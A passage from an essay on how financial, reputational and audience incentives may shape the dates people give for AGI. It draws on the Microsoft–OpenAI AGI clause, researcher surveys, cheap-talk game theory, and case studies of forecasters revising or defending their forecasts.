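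OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company and reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The two companies had apparently tried to prevent this in a 2023 agreement. According to documents that came to light in December 2024 and were quoted by Willison, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because this test depends on profits rather than ability, a popular chatbot that could never replace a scientist might count as AGI.

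In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived before then, but several valuable arrangements would still end if the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies removed these conditions as well.

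| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose if it had |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly with a profit test from 2023 | Its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods (which would end after 2030 anyway) |
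| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. Suppose that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion a year under the October 2025 terms. If the panel verified AGI a year sooner, OpenAI would save $10 billion. Microsoft would lose that sum but recover roughly $2.7 billion through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, leaving it about $7.3 billion worse off. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to want a late verdict, while OpenAI's other owners had a reason to want an early one.

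Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause now has no effect.

This is the clearest case of money depending on the word "AGI", but it gave the companies a motive to declare or deny that AGI had arrived, rather than to forecast when it would. OpenAI never declared AGI, though for six years it could have done so without review by an outside panel. A company that said whatever made it the most money might have tried, although the risk of a lawsuit from its main supplier of computing power would have been a strong deterrent.

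The end of the clause also offers a rare test of motive, because the companies' stakes changed while the evidence about AI stayed the same. Researchers could compare how executives at both companies defined AGI, and when they said it would arrive, in the months before and after April 2026, though nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would have to start well before the announcement, because the negotiators knew about the change before the public did.

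### What academics could lose

The field's history helps explain academic caution about AGI. The AAAI panel recalls several "winters" in which AI lost support after the field promised too much. Before the recent successes of deep learning, even many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" when describing their work. Academics learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead.

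Field and colleagues found that this attitude persists. A professor told them that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes. An interviewee at a frontier company said academics fear losing funding if they discuss such things. That remark is evidence of how company staff see universities, and only indirectly of how universities treat people.

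Academic critics also have a stake in the research that large language models have displaced. Someone who has spent 20 years on robots that learn through their bodies has a professional interest in the view that text alone can't produce real intelligence. In the AAAI panel's survey, 31% of respondents chose to answer the questions on this kind of research, known as embodied AI. Of those, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant to their own work, and 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI. The panel warns that these respondents are self-selected. Their work may have led them to believe in embodiment, or they may have chosen it because they already held that belief, just as company researchers may have chosen language models because they expected them to succeed.

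Universities also lack computing power, which gives academics a motive to care about the date but doesn't determine which date they should prefer. The panel notes that the leading models' scale and cost keep academics from developing them, and asks whether academics need much larger computing budgets. A professor who can't afford to train a large model has some reason to hope that large models are a dead end, but one who wants the government to pay for a national computing centre would do better to argue that AGI is close.

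### Do sceptics profit from doubt?

Gary Marcus, the critic whom Taylor thought researchers had mistreated, writes a newsletter that invites readers to subscribe. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), he compared Amodei's promises about disease to those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. He had just published an essay on why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares.

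Such criticism can be popular. A post on X reporting Amodei's prediction had 2.45 million views and 13,300 likes, while a mocking reply from the virologist Angela Rasmussen had 16,200 likes with about a ninth as many views. Marcus reproduced the post along with the replies he enjoyed most, so his selection doesn't measure general opinion.

That doesn't show that popularity or money shaped Marcus's views. Authors who expect AGI soon also sell books and newsletters. To show that either motive influenced him, one would need evidence that he would lose readers if he changed his mind and that this risk affects what he writes. Critics of the companies need the same kind of evidence before they attribute an executive's AGI date to the share price.

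Some scientists who aren't known as sceptics also doubt the companies' promises. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine. He calls himself a superfan of Demis Hassabis, so the reporter did not speak only to people hostile to AI. Hassabis also endorsed Topol's book *Super Agers*, and an endorsement from a company leader can help sell a book. But the scientists' doubts are about cures, and a biologist could expect AGI by 2030 and still think that clinical trials will delay a cure for cancer by decades.

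### What researchers have told surveys

The AAAI panel's survey is probably the most quoted evidence of academic doubt. According to The Decoder, the panel had 24 experienced researchers and its survey had 475 respondents. The Decoder also reports that 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were North American, while van der Weij's forum summary says 19% worked for companies. Among respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

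The question was about a method rather than a date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2032 could have answered "very unlikely". Someone who answered "unlikely" might still have seen a 20% chance that scaling would work. The phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous, because companies were training models to reason step by step by the time the panel reported in March 2025, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that was scaling or something new. The survey also predates the advances of 2026.

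The 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which themes to answer. Only 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If about as many people answered the AGI questions as answered those for that chapter or for embodied AI, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 170 respondents, who may have had the strongest opinions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 4,260 researchers answered questions about AI's risks and benefits. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey did not define AGI or ask when it would arrive. The results were published in March 2026, but the researchers answered in June and July 2024, before the AAAI panel's report came out. The two results are compatible, since a researcher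 can think both that AGI is inevitable and that today's methods won't produce it.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether public debate represents researchers' opinions, and concluded that a few powerful voices make the range of opinion look narrower than it is. Their best-known figure is that only 3% of the researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. But they counted some similar worries separately, and adding the answers about alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment brings the total to as much as 10%. The question also misses people who think extinction is possible but worry more about misinformation.

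If employers strongly influenced opinion, researchers in firms should have sounded more enthusiastic than those in universities. They were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%). Many of the firms don't build frontier models, and a researcher at a bank, for example, may be as tired of AI companies' promises as an academic is.

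### Does the employer make the difference?

No published survey has compared when industry and academic researchers expect AGI while controlling for both seniority and research field. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the two sectors but controlled for neither. In Field's earlier survey, which also controlled for neither, academics and industry staff gave similar answers on whether AGI is too far away to worry about.

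The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest a larger difference. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But all seven current company staff were research scientists, whereas the nine academics included five doctoral students and a postdoctoral fellow. The sample was also not random, since ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations and professional contacts, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. Even in this small group, views did not split strictly by employer, as one of the three professors saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

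Research field could matter more than seniority, which did not predict researchers' dates in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Suppose that language model researchers expect AGI in 2035 on average and robotics researchers expect it in 2055, whoever employs them. If 80% of company researchers and 30% of academics work on language models, the averages are:

companies: 0.8 × 2035 + 0.2 × 2055 = 2039

universities: 0.3 × 2035 + 0.7 × 2055 = 2049

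A survey would find a ten-year gap between AGI forecasts from companies and universities even though the employer had no effect on them. Comparing language model researchers only with one another would remove the gap. But this adjustment can also remove too much, because some people may have moved into language models for the salaries or because they already expected AGI soon.

Former AI company staff make a useful comparison because they have seen unreleased models but no longer draw the salary, although they may still own shares. Field and colleagues interviewed four, who had mixed views about how clear the path to AGI is. Mixed views would be expected if the job had influenced people's opinions, but also if doubters were more likely to leave.

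## Do people say different dates to different audiences?

People who have left an AI company can be fairly frank about when they expect AGI. Those who still work for one, or who want something from a minister, a donor or a journalist, have to consider how their listeners will react. They can tailor what they say to their audience without lying, and some ways of doing this are much less dishonest than others.

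### Lies, headlines, silence and definitions

Someone who says AGI will arrive in 2030 but expects it in 2045 is lying. There is no well-documented case of this among AGI forecasters. It would be hard to prove, because only the speaker knows what they believe, and anyone who gave different dates in private and in public could say they had changed their mind. Evidence is easier to find in finance, where forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) cites research on partisan stock analysts, who gain from what investors do after reading their forecasts.

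A speaker can also tell only part of the truth. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their scenario *AI 2027* after the year they thought most likely, although their median estimates were later. 80,000 Hours gave 2030 in one announcement of its new strategy and "within the next decade" in the following one. Both statements can be true, and the change may have been ordinary editing.

Other people say nothing, as the hosts of the confidential 2018 talk wanted their listeners to do. One forum user recalled that about ten years ago, people who weren't close to MIRI's circle were often discouraged from holding big events on AI safety, because handling the subject badly could so easily do harm.

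Finally, a speaker can use different definitions of AGI with different audiences. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI in its public charter, but its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly also included a profit test for AGI. An executive could have used one definition with Microsoft and the other with journalists, and honestly given them dates years apart, though nobody has shown that any executive did this.

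### How much can a biased speaker convey?

Suppose an adviser knows when AGI will arrive and a minister does not. The minister thinks every date from 2026 to 2066 is equally likely and wants to plan for the right one. The adviser wants the minister to plan for a date four years before AGI will arrive, perhaps because she thinks governments always prepare too slowly. The minister knows she wants this but can't check anything she says.

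Economists call such communication "cheap talk". Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, and that the ranges are narrower when the two sides' interests are closer. In the standard version of their model, the truth is a number x between 0 and 1. Here x is the nearness of AGI, so 0 means 2066 and 1 means 2026. The adviser's bias is 0.1, because four years is a tenth of the range. If the minister plans for a nearness of a, the two payoffs are:

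minister's payoff = −(a − x)²

adviser's payoff = −(a − x − 0.1)²

An adviser can't credibly give the minister an exact date. If the minister believed exact dates, an adviser who knew that AGI would arrive in 2046 would say 2042. The minister would learn to add four years. The adviser would then say 2038, the minister would add eight, and so on until the minister could learn nothing from the dates.

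But the adviser can still usefully say "soon" or "not soon". Call the dividing point t. A minister who hears "not soon" will plan for the middle of the lower range, t/2, and one who hears "soon" will plan for the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. When the truth is exactly t, the adviser must have no preference between the two messages, so the plan she wants must lie halfway between them:

t + 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.3

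A nearness of 0.3 corresponds to 2054, so "soon" means any date from 2026 to 2054 and "not soon" means 2054 to 2066. The minister plans for 2040 if the adviser says "soon" and for 2060 if she says "not soon". An adviser who knows that AGI will arrive in 2054 wants a plan for 2050, which is ten years from either of those plans. If the true date is earlier, she prefers to say "soon", and if it is later, she prefers "not soon", so she never has a reason to lie. But she says "soon" whether AGI is coming in 2028 or in 2050.

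She can't use a third message. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give a formula for the width of the first range, the one with the latest dates, when the speaker has a bias of b and uses N messages:

width = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

For a bias of 0.1, two messages give a width of 0.3, as above. Three give −0.07, which is impossible. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, works out the results for several biases. Converted to this example's 40 years, some of them are:

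| Adviser's bias | Messages she can use | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months (0.01) | 7 | 2.3 years |
| 2 years (0.05) | 3 | 5.0 years |
| 4 years (0.1) | 2 | 7.0 years |
| 10 years (0.25) | 1 | 11.5 years |

With only one message, the minister learns nothing. The adviser's bias also hurts her. If she could commit to telling the truth, the minister's plan would always be four years later than she wants. With a four-year bias and two messages, the plan typically misses her preferred date by about eight years.

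*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to conversations with witnesses, whose presence can make a speaker less precise. In one of its examples, a witness raises the speaker's effective bias from δ to δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 becomes 0.086, which is just enough to reduce the number of messages from three to two. An expert could therefore be more precise in a minister's office than at a public hearing without meaning to deceive anyone.

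Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. They also gave the speaker's role to eight language models, which mostly stated the true number plus their bias, so a listener who knew the bias could have subtracted it to get the true number. But people who hear an AGI date in a real conversation seldom know how large the speaker's bias is, or even its direction. Some will accept the date as stated, and others will discount an honest one.

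### Standing out and playing safe

Some forecasters care about looking good at forecasting but don't mind what ministers do with the dates they give. Ottaviani and Sørensen studied two versions of this motive, which push forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose forecasters share a rough expectation that AGI will arrive in 2050, and one of them also has private evidence pointing to 2030. If she considers the two equally reliable, her honest forecast is the average, 2040. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster wins, she does better by naming an earlier year, such as 2035. She is a little less likely to be right, but she will have fewer rivals if she is. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that all contestants have an incentive to put too much weight on their private evidence in this way, so their forecasts end up too far apart.

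A forecaster who wants a reputation for being well informed can have a reason to announce a date closer to the consensus than her own best guess. Her best guess is 2040, and the shared expectation is 2050. An audience that expects honesty can infer her private evidence from her forecast, and will later judge her by how close that evidence came to the truth. She therefore wants the audience to think her evidence pointed to 2040. The audience would expect an honest forecaster with that evidence to announce 2045, halfway between 2040 and the shared expectation, so she announces 2045.

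Such shading works only on a naive audience. Once listeners expect it, they stop taking forecasts so literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus but become less precise, much like the adviser's "soon".

The evidence they cite from economic and financial forecasting favours the contest theory, because unusually high forecasts tended to turn out too high. It may not carry over to AGI, because both theories assume that everyone eventually sees the outcome. Nobody will know for years who won a contest over AGI dates, but a forecaster with a startling date can get attention at once. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, which is mildly encouraging given how uncertain AGI dates are.

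The safe answer also depends on the community. A cautious person at a meeting of safety leaders might say 2033, while an equally cautious professor might say 2060 or decline to answer. A wish to stand out could likewise make one person say 2027 and another say "not this century". *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, competition and bias in a single model, and a well-known AGI forecaster could easily be subject to all three.

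### What Jack Clark held back

In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on policy, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 405*, that he wanted to be "more forthright" about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during the current US presidential term. He had hesitated to say so because he worried about backing policies that would make sense only if he was right.

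Until then he had recommended what he called "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These included independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies. But he was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and he thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough in that case.

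The measures he considered for that case would have serious drawbacks if the date was wrong. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for company staff and slow their work. Compulsory testing before release would also cause delays, and he recalled the backlash against a Californian AI bill the year before. Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses might win over policymakers, but if the misuses didn't happen, he could seem alarmist and leave people less willing to listen next time.

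Nothing in this account suggests that Clark gave anyone a false date. A policy that works for any date is often sensible when the date is uncertain. But an official who heard only his recommendations could not have guessed that he thought AGI-like systems might be two years away. That might have been worth knowing, even if the official then did nothing about it.

Clark's account also suggests that company leaders don't always gain by talking up early dates. An early date appeals to investors, but it also strengthens the case for rules that would slow the company down. Clark's reticence could have come from honest doubt about the policies, from his employer's interest in avoiding them, or from both. He said the way forward was to discuss the trade-offs more openly, which he began to do by publishing the essay.

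### Why call it *AI 2027*?

More than seven months after *AI 2027* came out, its authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

Critics can fairly object that the misunderstanding was predictable. Most people who see a year in a title will assume the authors expect the event by then, and many won't know the difference between a mode and a median. The mode is usually earlier and sounds more urgent. The title also helped the scenario stand out, as one would expect if the authors were competing for attention.

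The authors reply that their goal was accuracy and they were not urging readers to do anything in particular. They present the scenario as one of many possible futures. They say they wrote it one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. They also hoped that concrete predictions would let people see years later who had been right.

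A scenario has to follow a single path, and the most likely year is a defensible place to put its main events. Putting that year in the title is harder to defend, because the authors thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive by the end of it. They could easily have said so in a subtitle. But they did add a note about their medians to the top of the page, which they would hardly have done if they wanted to hide them. The title probably misled many readers, but it isn't good evidence that the authors meant to mislead anyone.

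### What companies say under oath, or nearly

At its release, *AI 2027* noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A chief executive who makes such a prediction in an interview faces few consequences if it turns out to be wrong. The State of AI, a news site, makes the same point about Anthropic's warnings of human extinction, which it says carry little risk and are commercially useful in ordinary publicity. In a prospectus, by contrast, the company can be held legally liable for what it tells investors.

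Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, therefore lets us compare the two. Its cover pages give no date for AGI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document, lists ten main takeaways for people who already know the company, and an AGI date is not among them. The risk section alone runs to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills's chart, so a date could still appear somewhere in the filing. But if Anthropic had told investors when to expect AGI, Mowshowitz would probably have put it near the top of his list.

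The filing is also less specific about danger than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern, but gives no probability. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger considerably and tries to sound as normal as it can.

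This probably doesn't mean that executives disbelieve the dates they give in interviews. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two kinds of economic model. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, while in the other they can say anything without penalty. A securities filing is closer to the first and an interview to the second. A careful lawyer would probably remove a date from a filing even if everyone at the company believed it, because a missed date could lead to a lawsuit and leaving it out would do the company no harm.

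Anthropic's business plan is more informative than the missing date. According to Mowshowitz, the plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI would improve AI with less and less human help, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Someone who thought AGI was 40 years away probably wouldn't build a company around that plan. Two weeks after the filing, investors did hear one dated promise, Amodei's prediction about diseases, but it was in a marketing video.

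### Is it ever right to shade a date?

People who give an earlier date than they believe usually want to prompt action. Governments act slowly, and someone who expects a disaster may feel that an honest "perhaps 2035" will get no response. One forum user argued that dramatic events generally go better when people have had time to plan. Another thought that a specific forecast could counter the feeling that AGI is vaguely inevitable and nothing can be done.

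People also move dates later to seem credible. An expert who expects AGI in 2029 might tell a committee "within 10 or 15 years" because a nearer date would make her sound like a crank. The committee may take her more seriously, but it will then plan for a later date than she expects.

The usual objection to early dates is that false alarms destroy trust. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that an adviser's forecasts are reliable, meaning that events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Otherwise her forecasts are worthless, and the events happen 30% of the time whatever she says. The adviser privately puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30% but tells the minister 80%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the minister's trust should become:

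0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 22%

If AGI does arrive, the minister's trust rises to 73%. Given her own odds, the adviser should expect it to average about 37%, so exaggerating lowers her expected credibility. If she had said 30%, the minister's trust would have stayed at 50% whether or not AGI arrived.

Exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive does serious harm beyond the damage to an adviser's reputation. An adviser who thinks early AGI would be catastrophic might accept that damage, because a good reputation in 2032 is worth little if the world was unprepared in 2030. But if many advisers exaggerate, ministers will learn to discount all warnings, including honest ones. Other forecasters who defer to the exaggerated dates will also become more confident for no reason. And a minister choosing between AI safety and hospitals needs the real odds. An adviser can instead say that a modest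 chance of AGI is reason enough to prepare, as Holden Karnofsky did in 2016, when he put the chance at 10% or more.

Early dates might also attract investors. One forum user feared that people who become convinced that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, will rush to invest in AI and so bring AGI closer. This concern applies to sincere early dates as much as to exaggerated ones. The lead contact for a paper on AI progress had shared the worry before publication but didn't think it had come true. In this researcher's experience, few people sincerely believed in early AGI without also being frightened by it, though worried people may have been more likely to get in touch. Venture capitalists who were merely impressed tended to back start-ups that build products on existing models, since most couldn't afford to invest in the largest companies. The researcher also hadn't noticed any jump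 in Nvidia's share price.

The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing frontier models, argues that advocates should mostly stop talking about dates. On this view, the danger has been too high and too close for at least two years, and a good proposal shouldn't depend on each new forecast. The leader also argues that dates cause panic, invite quibbling about numbers, and lead people to drop projects that would produce results in 2029 for quicker but worse ones, as if work unfinished by the median forecast year had no value. But the leader accepts that a good estimate can sometimes help with planning or outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

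A critic agreed that people plan too much around a single median year, but replied that most of the people who will make the important decisions don't yet expect powerful AI within the decade. Careful forecasts have helped get the attention of some of them, including some in government. The PauseAI leader would rather persuade the public first and expects politicians to follow.

Both Clark and the head of PauseAI US look for policies that don't depend on when AGI arrives, but they choose very different ones. Clark's have small enough downsides to be worthwhile even if AGI is far off. An indefinite pause would have a large downside if AGI were safe or 40 years away, because people would go without AI's benefits in the meantime. A pause makes sense regardless of the date only to someone already convinced that the danger is high, so people who leave out the date still have to argue about the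 size of the risk.

### Comparing public and private dates

An anonymous survey could show how much people change their dates to suit an audience, but no published survey has asked the same people for both a public and a private date. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates ten years earlier than surveys did. Speakers may exaggerate, or people who expect AGI early may just be more likely to speak up. In other cases, public dates may be later than private ones. One forum user noted that published models sometimes give later dates than one hears from AI company staff and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area.

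The organisers of the 2026 Summit may already have useful data in the answers that attendees did not agree to publish. If the median of those answers is noticeably different from the median of the 59 published ones, attendees were more willing to publish some dates than others.

Asking people directly whether they misstate their dates is unlikely to work, but researchers could use a list experiment, a standard method for sensitive questions. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have given an AGI date more than five years away from my real estimate". Nobody could tell who had counted the fifth statement, but if the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.1, it would be true of about 10% of people. To detect a share that small reliably, researchers would need roughly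 1,600 people in each half. The total of 3,200 is slightly more than the 2,778 AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, and far more than any meeting of safety leaders could supply.

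## Does a public forecast make it harder to change one's mind?

A list experiment would protect people who have kept their real AGI date private. Well-known forecasters have a different problem, because many people remember the views they published under their own names. When the evidence changes, they can revise their forecast in public or defend it. Reputational lock-in is a forecaster's reluctance to revise a forecast because they are publicly known for it.

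### Thinking before and after a commitment

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself to others "accountability". Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked people for their opinions on controversial political issues and for the thoughts behind them. Some people believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and others afterwards.

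People who had not yet stated an opinion and knew their audience's views tended to move towards those views, which takes little effort. If they didn't know the audience's views, they thought harder and tried to anticipate objections. But people who had already stated an opinion spent most of their effort justifying it.

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know about it in advance, as Kunda had already noted. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have no known view of its own, and judge how people reasoned rather than how things turned out.

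AGI forecasters seldom work under those conditions. Their audiences usually have well-known views, and most listeners will judge them by the date they forecast. An author who names a year in a book and then answers questions about it for a decade is in much the same position as the people who spent their effort on justification. A LEAP panelist is in a better position because the panel gets new questions every month.

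The comparison with AGI forecasters has limits, because participants in such experiments usually have no professional record to protect and lose nothing by being wrong. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with the staff of several advertising agencies, in which accountability had considerably different effects from those in the laboratory. It sometimes led people to stress whatever was acceptable to those they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described a temporary version of this, which he called "elastic-band shifts", where people move towards their audience's view and return to their own when the audience has gone.

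### When revising costs trust and when it earns it

Suppose an audience thinks a forecaster is 70% likely to be a good one. Over a few years, 20% of good forecasters have to make a large revision, and 50% of poor ones do. If she makes one, and the audience knows nothing else, its trust in her should fall to:

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 48%

A little-known forecaster avoids most of this loss. If only a tenth of her listeners remember the date she gave before, their average trust falls to about 68%.

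Now suppose that everyone has seen strong new evidence, and that 80% of good forecasters revise in response but only 40% of poor ones do. By the same calculation, trust in a forecaster who revises rises to 82%, and trust in one who doesn't falls to 44%. Famous forecasters now have more reason to revise, because more people notice whether they do.

A famous forecaster should find it hardest to revise a forecast when the reasons are private or technical and the audience sees only that the date has changed. Revising should be much easier just after a public event that surprised everyone. If so, having made a public forecast would delay revisions rather than prevent them, and many forecasters would revise at the same time.

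### Cotra's forecast lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year, including one for the longest software tasks, by METR's measure, that an AI could complete half the time. The record was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently, and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

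By 5 March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer believed this. METR, where she now works, had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. The estimate was very uncertain (5 to 66 hours). But even if progress had immediately slowed to the old trend, the figure would have reached about 35 hours after ten more months. Her new guess was over 100 hours, far outside the range she had thought likely in January.

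This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a public forecast makes it much harder to change one's mind. She revised the forecast ten months before anyone could have declared it wrong, and put the admission in the title. But it was an easy case, because the forecast was a seven-week-old one about a benchmark, and she was known mainly for her 2020 report. However, she has also moved the date forecast in that report earlier.

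The word "again" suggests another problem, which is repeated revision in the same direction. If a forecaster expects to raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 40% to 50% next year, she should raise it now. Her revisions should then be about as likely to go one way as the other (strictly, the average expected change in a probability should be zero). Someone who keeps revising in the same direction may be reacting too little to each piece of news. Lock-in could cause that, but so could doubt about whether the recent speed-up would last, which was the reason Cotra gave. A short run can also be luck, since four revisions in a row will all go the same way one time in eight if each is equally likely to go either way.

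### Marcus after the results in mathematics

In February 2025, Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, and that companies had invested roughly half a trillion dollars in an idea he had long thought unlikely to work. That July, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy". Todd also names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw what happened in 2026.

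In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Marcus called this "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). In October OpenAI released hundreds of new results. Marcus complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the company had explained almost nothing about its method. He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of software that checks proofs, with no value outside mathematics.

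Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that AI could not have done it without Alpöge, that it did not mean AGI had arrived, and that the method depended on Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he thought had led to little else.

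Alpöge's account gives some support to the first of these points. In the letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he guided the work to the right starting point. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which makes Claude sound like more than a tool.

Marcus's post about the proof does not mention Schmidt's forecast. It does recall his own 2024 prediction that methods whose results a computer can check would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. The omission is not evidence of his motives, since a post about a new proof needn't review its author's past remarks, though a critic could object that he recalled the prediction that succeeded and left out the one that failed. Doubting Schmidt was common at the time. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected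 a proof in about 2035.

The 2024 prediction matters more because Marcus called mathematics a special case before AI succeeded at it. He could therefore praise the proof and keep his doubts about AGI without contradicting himself. If he had first made the claim afterwards, it would look like an excuse. He names biology, business and robotics as fields where the same approach should help much less. If AI makes comparable advances there and he then finds a new reason why they don't count, lock-in will become a more plausible explanation.

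### LeCun and Chollet

Yann LeCun and François Chollet are also known for doubting large language models, though neither has given an especially late date for AGI. In February 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that such models were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. In October 2024 he said that human-level AI could take years, if not a decade, and that it would need "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. About a year later he left Meta to start a company that builds such systems. Basing his career on the idea suggests that he believes it, but it also gives him more to lose by changing his mind.

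Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. In June 2024, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's show, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn so much attention away from other ideas. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC, compared with 5% for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Chollet published the result himself and called it a surprising and important advance, but wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He released a harder version of the test a few months later.

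The harder test may be a case of moving the goalposts, or it may be normal practice once a benchmark becomes too easy. Either way, Chollet had committed to a test that could prove him wrong about what models can do, and he reported the score when it went against him. LeCun's claim is harder to check, because a model that succeeds can always include some new component that makes it more than a language model.

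### Everyone revises at once

In November 2026 a large group of forecasters revised their forecasts within about three weeks, after METR's report on how fast Anthropic was making progress. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the military news outlet Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The outlet began its headline with the admission of error, presumably because it expected this to attract readers.

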